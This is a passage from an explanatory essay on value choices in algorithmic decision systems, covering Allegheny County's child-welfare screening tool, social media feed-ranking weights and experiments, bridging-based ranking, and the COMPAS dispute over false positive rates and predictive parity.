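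The county looks beyond the named child because its staff must assess every child on a referral, as they did before the tool existed. It also acknowledges in its documents that the choice of which child to record as the alleged victim is somewhat arbitrary. If the screener saw only that child's score, they could miss a sibling in greater danger. But using every child's score disadvantages larger families, because each additional child is another chance of a high score. If three siblings each had a separate 15 per cent chance of scoring 18 or more, their household's chance would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real effect is smaller. Still, Vaithianathan and colleagues report that 24 per cent of referrals met the high-risk rule, although scores of 18 to 20 cover only 15 per cent of children by design.

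The household rule also affects racial groups differently. When the auditors scored children individually, Black children were about as likely as other children to receive most of the possible scores. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households high risk and 20 per cent of other households. Following the county's practice, the auditors counted a household as Black if anyone on the referral was Black. Family size does not explain the gap, since Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

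A design that shows every child's score already exists in a similar tool, which *Better Together?* (2025) tested in a field experiment. The screen workers used, pictured in the paper, puts the highest score in the most prominent place and includes a chart of how often children with each score enter foster care. Workers can still give too much weight to the highest score, but they can see which child it belongs to.

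### The threshold

For a high-risk family, the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. A supervisor can override this, but under the 2018 version had to explain why in writing. Moving the threshold from 18 to 17 would bring in another five per cent of children, and more once the household rule applies. The county would then miss fewer children in danger, but it would also intrude on more families who pose no danger.

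A matching rule applies to low scores. In 2019 the tool recommended dismissing a report if every score was below 11 and all the children were at least 12 years old, which covered 4 per cent of referrals. The county has since extended the rule to scores up to 12 and children from the age of seven, without changing the model's predictions. This spares more families an investigation, but makes one less likely for a neglected eight-year-old with a low score.

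### The county's case

The county defends the tool by comparing it with the earlier process, in which screeners searched records by hand and had no standard way to weigh them. According to an older version of the department's page on the tool, screeners dismissed 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. These risk levels seem to be based on the model's scores. If so, the figures show that screeners disagreed with the model, but not that the screeners were wrong.

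The Californian trial gives better support. Its researchers compared their model with the checklist that the state's caseworkers already used, taking the 7 per cent of children rated most at risk under each method. In the model's group, 74.9 per cent entered foster care, against 50.3 per cent in the checklist's group. Investigators confirmed abuse for 33.0 per cent of the model's group and 12.8 per cent of the checklist's, so a county that gives up predictive software may go back to something less accurate.

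Before the launch, the philosopher Tim Dare and the child-welfare scholar Eileen Gambrill reviewed the ethics of the tool for the county. They judged it appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives and because failing to use the most accurate measure would also raise ethical problems. This is a good argument for using some model rather than none, but it can't be used to choose between two models of nearly equal accuracy when only one counts an old probation record against a family.

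The county also commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises the second, which compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The chance of an investigation rose by two percentage points overall, falling for children with low scores and rising for those with high ones. Fewer investigations led to a removal within six months. The tool may have contributed to this drop, because removals did not fall significantly after abuse reports, for which the county does not use the tool.

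The racial gap in the share of investigations that led the county to open a case for services shrank by 92 per cent. The gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent and the gap in removals by 100 per cent, but the summary marks neither change as statistically significant. The later period also included the Covid-19 pandemic and other changes in county policy, so these results can't be attributed to the tool alone.

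The economist Katherine Rittenhouse and co-authors found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-scoring referrals. The county's summary lists a 2023 draft among "other independent studies", although Rittenhouse's co-authors were Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. In May 2026, a journal accepted a revised version with the same main conclusion.

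This result is compatible with the audit. Rittenhouse compares children with similar scores and finds that screeners now treat them more alike. The auditors examine how families get their scores and find that Black households receive high ones more often. A county can reduce the first inequality while the second persists. Which of them counts as unfair depends partly on whether differences in past removals reflect real danger, a question that also arises in disputes over error rates.

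Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon have given up similar software (Saxena and Guha, 2023, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*). Los Angeles has since adopted a model from largely the same team that built Allegheny's. Allegheny County was still using its tool in October 2026.

### Screeners who override the score

Screeners see the tool's score but can decide against it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' actual decisions with those that would have followed if they had always obeyed the tool. The screeners' judgement narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by 11 percentage points. Some screeners thought the tool gave families higher scores for past contact with public agencies, and they disregarded a high score if it seemed to come mainly from poverty.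 In an article on the study, GroupLens, some of the authors' research lab, quotes a screener who said that a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on a family's present situation.

The Stanford evaluators compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone. Screeners and the tool together seem to have produced smaller racial gaps than either would have alone. Screeners also seem to use their own judgment. A fault in the tool's first year made it display some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

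But the screeners were partly guessing at how the tool worked. The county's 2024 review cites interviews in which they did not know what data it used or how it weighed the data. Some ran it repeatedly with slightly different entries to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The county now plans more training and feedback on which overrides improve or weaken performance. If the county measures performance by how well decisions predict removals, the feedback could discourage screeners from making the corrections that Cheng and colleagues observed.

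More recent evidence suggests that scores may have little influence on many cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or very low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match them. They attributed their disagreements with the algorithm to its reliance on old data and its lack of information about the family's situation. They did not object to such tools on principle.

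### Parents and workers who reject the model

Many people with experience of the child-welfare system object to predictive models on principle. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom an agency had investigated or child-welfare workers, and many were both. A few lawyers, students and others also took part. The researchers explained how predictive models work, asked about their advantages and drawbacks, and invited ideas for changing the models or the system. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed.

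Their main complaint was that agencies punish families who need help, and that a risk score would lead to more of this punishment. After one parent called a domestic violence hotline, she was investigated and the agency took her child. She expected that parents would now have to fight "this computer system" as well as the agency. Caseworkers worried that they would be blamed if they disagreed with a score and the child was then harmed. The few supporters thought a model might reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

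Some participants wanted to use the data to judge the agency. The head of a private child-welfare organisation, who had grown up in foster care, argued that six past cases in a family's file mean the agency failed to help six times. The tool uses the same history as evidence about the family. Others proposed software to advise teachers and doctors when not to report a family, or giving parents the money that agencies spend on models.

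The county replied in its 2024 review that these concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that participants had not seen the evidence of shrinking racial gaps, and that some were criticising child welfare in general. Both points are fair, and the sample had other weaknesses. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and a parents' organisation, and most participants lived in New York or California. Very few had been in foster care as children, and nobody under 18 took part, so the people whom a missed report would hurt most were barely represented. But smaller racial gaps would not satisfy someone who thinks the agency investigates too many families of every race. That person disagrees with the county about whether the tool should exist, which the evaluations did not examine.

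Some of the same participants would accept a model that sent families help instead of investigators. The county's Hello Baby model, which *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts with the screening tool, sorts families into three levels of early support. Even this kind of model made some participants uneasy, because staff who deliver help may also report what they see. One caseworker observed that the families people keep reporting are those with the most contact with public services.

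## How value choices enter a feed ranking

Nobody reviews the order of posts in a social media feed before users see it, whereas a screener in Allegheny County can overrule a score before it affects a family. The values built into the ranking formula therefore immediately affect everyone who opens the app. The company can also change the formula at any time, often without telling users.

### From predictions to a score

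Designers make value choices even in the quick first step, which picks the candidate posts to be scored. If they draw most candidates from accounts a person already follows, an unknown creator's post may never be scored, even if it would have scored well.

The weighted total that orders the candidates can be written as a formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

Suppose post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a claim about a school closure that people are arguing over. The table gives the predictions for one user and the scores under two sets of weights.

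| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if a comment counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

The photo scores higher under equal weights, and the argument scores much higher under the other set. The order changes once a comment counts for more than one and a half likes. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the designers' choice of weight determines which post ranks higher. The formula also counts all comments equally unless someone builds a way to tell congratulations from abuse.

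Designers also decide which reactions to count. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, a law review essay, contrasts YouTube's emphasis on watch time with TikTok's mixture of likes, comments and viewing. YouTube relied on clicks until about 2011 or 2012. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two compatible explanations for the switch to watch time. One is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time may have been a better sign that people liked what they found. The other is that longer sessions made room for more advertising. A viewer who stays up too late watching videos might accept the first explanation and still object to ranking by watch time.

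### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Mark Zuckerberg promised in January 2018 that Facebook's feed would favour friends and family, his staff had already turned that aim into the point system behind the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric. The metric also had a commercial purpose. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from leaked documents that the company feared people might eventually leave.

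Staff had little more than a month to set the weights. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. They settled on this scale for the first half of 2018:

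- a like: 1 point
- an emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text: 5 points
- a reply to an event invitation: 15 points (Hagey and Horwitz give 30)
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points

The ranking counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or word fragments. It then multiplied the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

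The scale departed from "meaningful" in several ways. The survey had found that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and that many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Yet a reshare with a few words added earned the top score. A five-word insult from a stranger earned nine points (30 × 0.3), as many as nine likes from friends if those counted in full. The experiments measured what made people post more, not what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook did not seem to have asked people about the content of the posts and comments.

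The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments, and more people used Facebook each day. The leaked documents conflict on whether people spent less time there, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but many said in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse.

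Publishers objected too. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that autumn that the formula rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Its traffic had dropped by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, so Peretti was not a neutral source. But a Facebook researcher who looked into the complaint found that negative comments were associated with more clicks on BuzzFeed's links, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

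Political parties in several countries told Facebook that the formula had changed how they campaigned. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties have an interest in blaming someone else for their own attacks, but they volunteered this account to the company, which lends it some credibility. In the United States, Republican leaders had a different objection. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for limiting conservative and pro-Trump videos. Unlike Peretti, who accepted the value Facebook claimed to be serving but disputed how it was measured, Parscale disputed the value itself.

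### Taking the weights back

Undoing one of these choices could take years, as it did with the "angry" reaction. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that the reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020, and zero that September. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, abusive political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for some emojis that year, but Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute because it meant valuing some emotions over others. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

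The deciding factor in cutting the weight of angry reactions to zero was further research showing that people disliked getting them on their own posts. Staff also asked the communications team whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public. After the cut, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, disputes that Facebook's formula favoured anger. "Love" had the same extra weight as "angry", and people used it about 25 times as often (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million). This is a fair correction to the headlines, since the designers were rewarding strong emotion in general. But it does not justify the weight, because the angry clicks were concentrated on the posts that Facebook was trying to limit, and removing those clicks from the formula reduced the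 spread of such posts.

Facebook also tended to set very high weights for new features that it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count for up to 600 times its normal weight until the company capped the figure at 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021. Until late 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. High scores could also make the company's safety measures ineffective. The usual penalty for a post that the software classified as harmful was to halve its score. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

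In spring 2020 Facebook stopped ranking posts about politics and health higher when people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on them. A leaked line about a "material trade-off with MSI" (meaningful social interactions) concerned a plan to extend this change to other subjects.

Meta then tried to limit politics as a category. It began showing less political content in 2021, and Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reports that the company attributed this to user feedback. In 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user changed a setting. An article in The Conversation, *Instagram and Threads are limiting political content. This is terrible for democracy*, objected that Meta defined politics broadly enough to include anything "potentially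 related to" laws, elections or social topics. That definition could cover a post about disability benefits or a local school.

Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. Instagram's Adam Mosseri said that many people had asked for political content and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around it (The Washington Times, 2025). Under its current policy, *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025), Meta treats political posts more like any others. Facebook users who want less politics can still change a setting, according to an update to Stepanov and Gupta (2021), *Political Content in Feeds*, the post that announced the original limits. Meta cited users' wishes to justify both the limits and their removal. Some users surely wanted each, but the default applied to everyone who never opened the settings.

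### What the platforms have disclosed

The public knows Facebook's weights mainly because an employee leaked them. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Its model at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or staying on a post for two minutes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. A newsletter by helloai, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, puts two of the weights at about −369 for reporting a post and +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. At these weights, a 1 per cent chance of a report would cancel out nearly a 5 per cent chance of such a reply.

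X published a new system on 20 January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to release all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code in the repository that X (2026) updated on 15 May combines posts from accounts the user follows with others that it finds, and ranks them all with a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes the system as replacing hand-written rules with a model that learns from each user's past behaviour.

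When a ranking system learns from behaviour, engineers no longer have to specify what makes a post interesting. But someone at X still decided that the system should raise posts a user will probably like and lower posts from accounts the user will probably block. To check the effects of these choices, outsiders need the current weights and the trained model as well as the code. Platforms also change weights often. Twitter had already updated its 2023 file by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote about it. European Union law now requires very large platforms to document their ranking criteria, but Gamba and colleagues cite early audits that found large gaps between the documents and what researchers could observe.

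### People the formula leaves out

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) lists users, content producers, platforms and people who do not use the system among those whose values matter. Their interests can clash over a single video. For example, a parent might film a teacher losing her temper and post the clip. Many viewers want to watch and argue about it, and the parent wants as many viewers as possible. The teacher wants no one to see it. An advertiser wants to reach these viewers but may not want its brand beside the clip, and the platform wants them to keep scrolling and come back tomorrow.

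The ranking formula contains predictions about only one of these groups, the viewers. The parent benefits whenever viewers react. The teacher may not have an account, and if she does, her report of the clip counts as one user's feedback. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large negative weight to the chance that a viewer would report a post, which is not a prediction about the person shown in it. Such a weight might even harm people it appears to protect, if opponents of an unpopular creator report everything the creator posts.

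Creators depend on a ranking formula they did not agree to and seldom see. Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook's change was the last straw after years of shifting policies. Advertisers have more influence, since they supplied nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. But their wishes mostly enter outside the feed ranking because, as Stray and colleagues note, a separate system with its own objective often chooses the advertisements. A platform may also compete on its own service. Gamba and colleagues cite an audit that found Amazon's recommendations favoured the company's own brands over comparable products from other sellers.

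Even a single user's interests can conflict. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should show them the dieting videos they have asked for. A ranking formula that follows the request preserves the user's control over the feed but may damage their health.

### What people click and what they say they want

Companies usually defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what they want, which they infer from people's behaviour. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. The two can differ because people click on impulse and because they describe themselves to researchers as more high-minded than they are.

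Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. They judged each tweet's tone, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

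The ranked tweets were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Users wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18, but across tweets of all kinds they slightly preferred the ranked ones, by 0.06. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed. In this study, therefore, the complaint that engagement ranking gives people things they don't want holds for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole.

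Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the tweets they had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side fell, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on people's stated wishes might thus be more pleasant and more one-sided. However, the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the list did not shift towards the reader's own side.

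A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), reached a more hopeful result. The researchers surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 who followed news on social media, then interviewed 20 of them. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage with the reliable sources any more.

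Kim and colleagues selected the 20 people because they showed this gap, so the results do not indicate how common it is. The test was also easy to meet. A person qualified by engaging with low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none, but one coin is hardly a rejection when an equal division of ten coins among eight posts would give each 1.25.

The interviews are more informative about what people value. In a small co-design exercise, participants chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. Their feeds overlapped less with an engagement ranking than random feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. Their political mix was about as wide as that of the engagement ranking. Participants cared most about trustworthiness and diversity, but also included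 posts the fictional user would enjoy.

The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether stated preferences narrow a feed. Milli's participants said which tweets they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's decided what would be good for somebody else, using a set of posts that the researchers had balanced in advance. People may sincerely want varied news for the public and friendlier news for themselves. A designer who consults users therefore has to decide whether to ask what they want to see or what they think is good for the public.

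### Experiments on live feeds

Audits compare what different rankings show, and experiments can test whether those differences change the people who see them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on X without the platform's permission. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they opened the site. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four.

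The study ran for ten days, and the extension changed no feeds for the first three. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the detailed results. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds. By the end of the week, this group felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds stayed the same. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added flagged posts, and the treatment group ended 2.48 degrees cooler. The researchers equate these shifts with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The effects are still small, and the uncertainty range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People whose flagged posts were pushed down also reported less anger and sadness while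 scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

The treatments had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, but I don't think two modest samples are enough to show that a platform could make the change without reducing engagement. The reshare rate was 0.46 per cent in the group with fewer hostile posts, against 0.74 per cent in the control group, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would want to know whether that difference was real.

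Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the ranked feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and paid them to keep using the assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the study.

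Among these users, switching to the ranked feed increased use of X and shifted opinions in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Most of the change occurred among Republicans and independents. Hostility between the parties did not change measurably, perhaps because the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in many ways at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the most hostile posts.

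Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. This may be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the ranking off, found no political effects. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with and may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. If the explanation is right, offering long-standing users a chronological option will do little to undo the ranking's existing effects.

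X's ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. It boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. An earlier study found a tilt towards right-wing content after Twitter introduced its ranking in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. A formula that rewards reactions can favour one side without containing any term for politics, so these results do not prove that anyone at X set out to favour conservatives. The chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, so it is not a neutral standard.

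### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Bridging-based ranking prioritises items approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its outside fact-checkers with a similar programme (Xinhua, *Meta to phase back in political content on social platforms*, 2025).

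The software does not ask the raters about their politics. It looks for patterns in their past ratings and gives each rater a position on the main line of disagreement that it finds. It then estimates two numbers for each note: a slope, which measures how much the ratings depend on the rater's position, and a base, which is the approval left over once the software has allowed for that. In simplified form:

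predicted rating = base + slope × rater's position

Suppose 80 raters sit at position +1 and 20 at −1. Ninety per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller find note P helpful, while 60 per cent of each group find note Q helpful. P would win a majority vote, by 74 votes to 60. P has a base of 0.5 and a slope of 0.4, while Q has a base of 0.6 and a slope of zero. Bridging ranks notes by the base, so Q wins, and the larger group can't decide the result by numbers alone.

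Designers could rank a whole feed this way by giving more weight to approval from both sides. The Polish party that turned to attacks would then gain less from them, because its opponents would seldom approve. Bridging also avoids some of the judgement in the method Piccardi and colleagues used, in which researchers specify the features of a harmful post. One of their eight features is opposition to bipartisanship, but a voter who thinks the other party threatens democracy may see refusing to compromise with it as a duty.

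Yet bridging also favours a value, agreement, and people can reasonably put other values first. It may rank a true report of corruption low because only opponents of the people exposed like it. The Facebook employee who defended angry posts for the sake of protest movements could object to bridging too, since a movement often begins with a claim that most people reject. The ranking also depends on which divide the software bridges. If it finds that raters split mainly between left and right, a post that both sides enjoy can rank highly even if it insults a small minority with members on each.

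Defenders can reply that every ranking favours something and that a low-ranked post remains available. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, similarly told Northeastern University's news site that her team removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. This defence works better against the charge of censorship than against the charge of bias, because few people scroll far enough to find the lowest-ranked posts.

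Bridging, which favors content that people who usually disagree both approve of, is easier to justify for notes than for feeds. A note appears under someone else's post with the platform's backing, and it will persuade few of its intended readers unless some of them already find it fair. A feed also includes news, jokes, grief and dissent, much of which need not appeal to both sides.

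## When a formal definition of fairness conflicts with what people mean

Designers often hope to settle arguments about fairness by writing it down as a formula and checking the system against it. Sometimes each side has its own formula, and no realistic system can satisfy both. In other cases, a system meets its formula exactly, but the people it affects still do not get what its designers promised.

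### The dispute over COMPAS

In Broward County, Florida, judges have used COMPAS, the re-arrest score, mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and looked up which defendants had a new arrest within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest. The counts for Black and white defendants were:

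| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had a new arrest. Among those who did not, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 per cent) had received a higher score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). These percentages are the false positive rates. The opposite error favoured white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants had low scores.

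Northpointe, the vendor, compared rearrest rates among defendants with higher scores. Of the 2,174 Black defendants in this group, 63 per cent had a new arrest, against 59 per cent of the 854 white defendants. Statisticians call it predictive parity when these two shares are equal, and here they nearly were. The company argued that the error rates ProPublica had compared were of "no practical use to a practitioner", because a judge sees a score and does not yet know who will be arrested.

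Northpointe's measure shows how far a judge can trust a high score. In ProPublica's reply to the company, the reporters took the perspective of a defendant who will stay out of trouble and wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told them that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

The two measures are easy to confuse. At one point in the reply, the reporters wrote that 45 per cent of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23 per cent of white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had received higher scores. Among defendants with higher scores, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the error rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

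### Why both measures cannot be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties the two measures together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who have a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high score who have a new arrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score.
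- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest who had a high score.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, N × p have a new arrest, and the software gives N × p × (1 − FNR) of them a high score. For each of these correct predictions, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the last two expressions gives the total number of false positives. Dividing that total by the N × (1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

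Suppose software that predicts new arrests has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have a new arrest, and the software flags 325 of them. Those 325 make up 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 217 of the 500 people with no new arrest, or 43 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The software flags 260 of the 400 people with a new arrest and about 173 of the 600 without one, or 29 per cent of those 600.

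In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe was therefore right that a score with predictive parity would produce unequal error rates. Chouldechova found a significant imbalance even at a cut-off of 7, though some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for average scores at about the same time.

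### Choosing between the measures

Someone therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, and each choice has a drawback. If the designers in the example gave both groups a false negative rate of 35 per cent and a false positive rate of 36 per cent, 64 per cent of high scores would be correct in the first group and 55 per cent in the second. A judge who detained everyone with a high score would detain people in the second group on weaker evidence. The designers would probably also need a separate cut-off for each group, so two defendants with the same score could get different labels. They could instead keep the PPV at 0.6 and lower the first group's false positive rate to 29 per cent, but the software would then miss 57 per cent of that group's future arrests instead of 35 per cent.

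Some choices are still better than others, depending on how the score is used. Where a high score can keep someone in jail, a false positive may keep a harmless person there, which is a strong reason to care about false positive rates. Chouldechova points out that US federal courts use another score to direct help to people at high risk. People whom that score misses may go without help, so false negatives matter more. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the formula contains no term for what happens to a person after the score. Amsterdam had to make this kind of choice when it tested software for detecting welfare fraud.

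The size of the gap also depends on the predictor's accuracy. With a PPV of 0.8 and the same false negative rate, the false positive rates in the example would be 16 and 11 per cent, a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 14. COMPAS was right about 61 per cent of the time in ProPublica's analysis. Unequal base rates explain why it had a gap, but a more accurate predictor could have had a smaller one. A court can also make false positives less harmful by responding to a high score with something milder than detention.

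### Base rates and policing

The base rate, which the argument so far has treated as a fact about defendants, is a count of arrests. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit another offence, and that police catch nine in ten of the offenders in one group and six in ten in the other. The recorded base rates will be 45 and 30 per cent, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study of another risk score, in which Canadian researchers suspected that "systematic bias within the justice system" might distort measures of reoffending in the United States.

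The equation still holds despite this objection, since it applies to any yes-or-no outcome. But the objection weakens the inference from predictive parity to fairness, because a score that accurately predicts biased arrests can have predictive parity. It also weakens ProPublica's figures. An offender with a high score whom the police never catch counts as a false positive, and there will be more such people in the group that police watch less. Arrest data alone cannot show how much of the 12-point difference in base rates comes from policing, so the true error rates are unknown.

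The base rate also depends on how researchers assemble their data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error raised the overall two-year re-arrest rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error also affected the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates central to ProPublica's complaint.

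### What people call fair when groups differ

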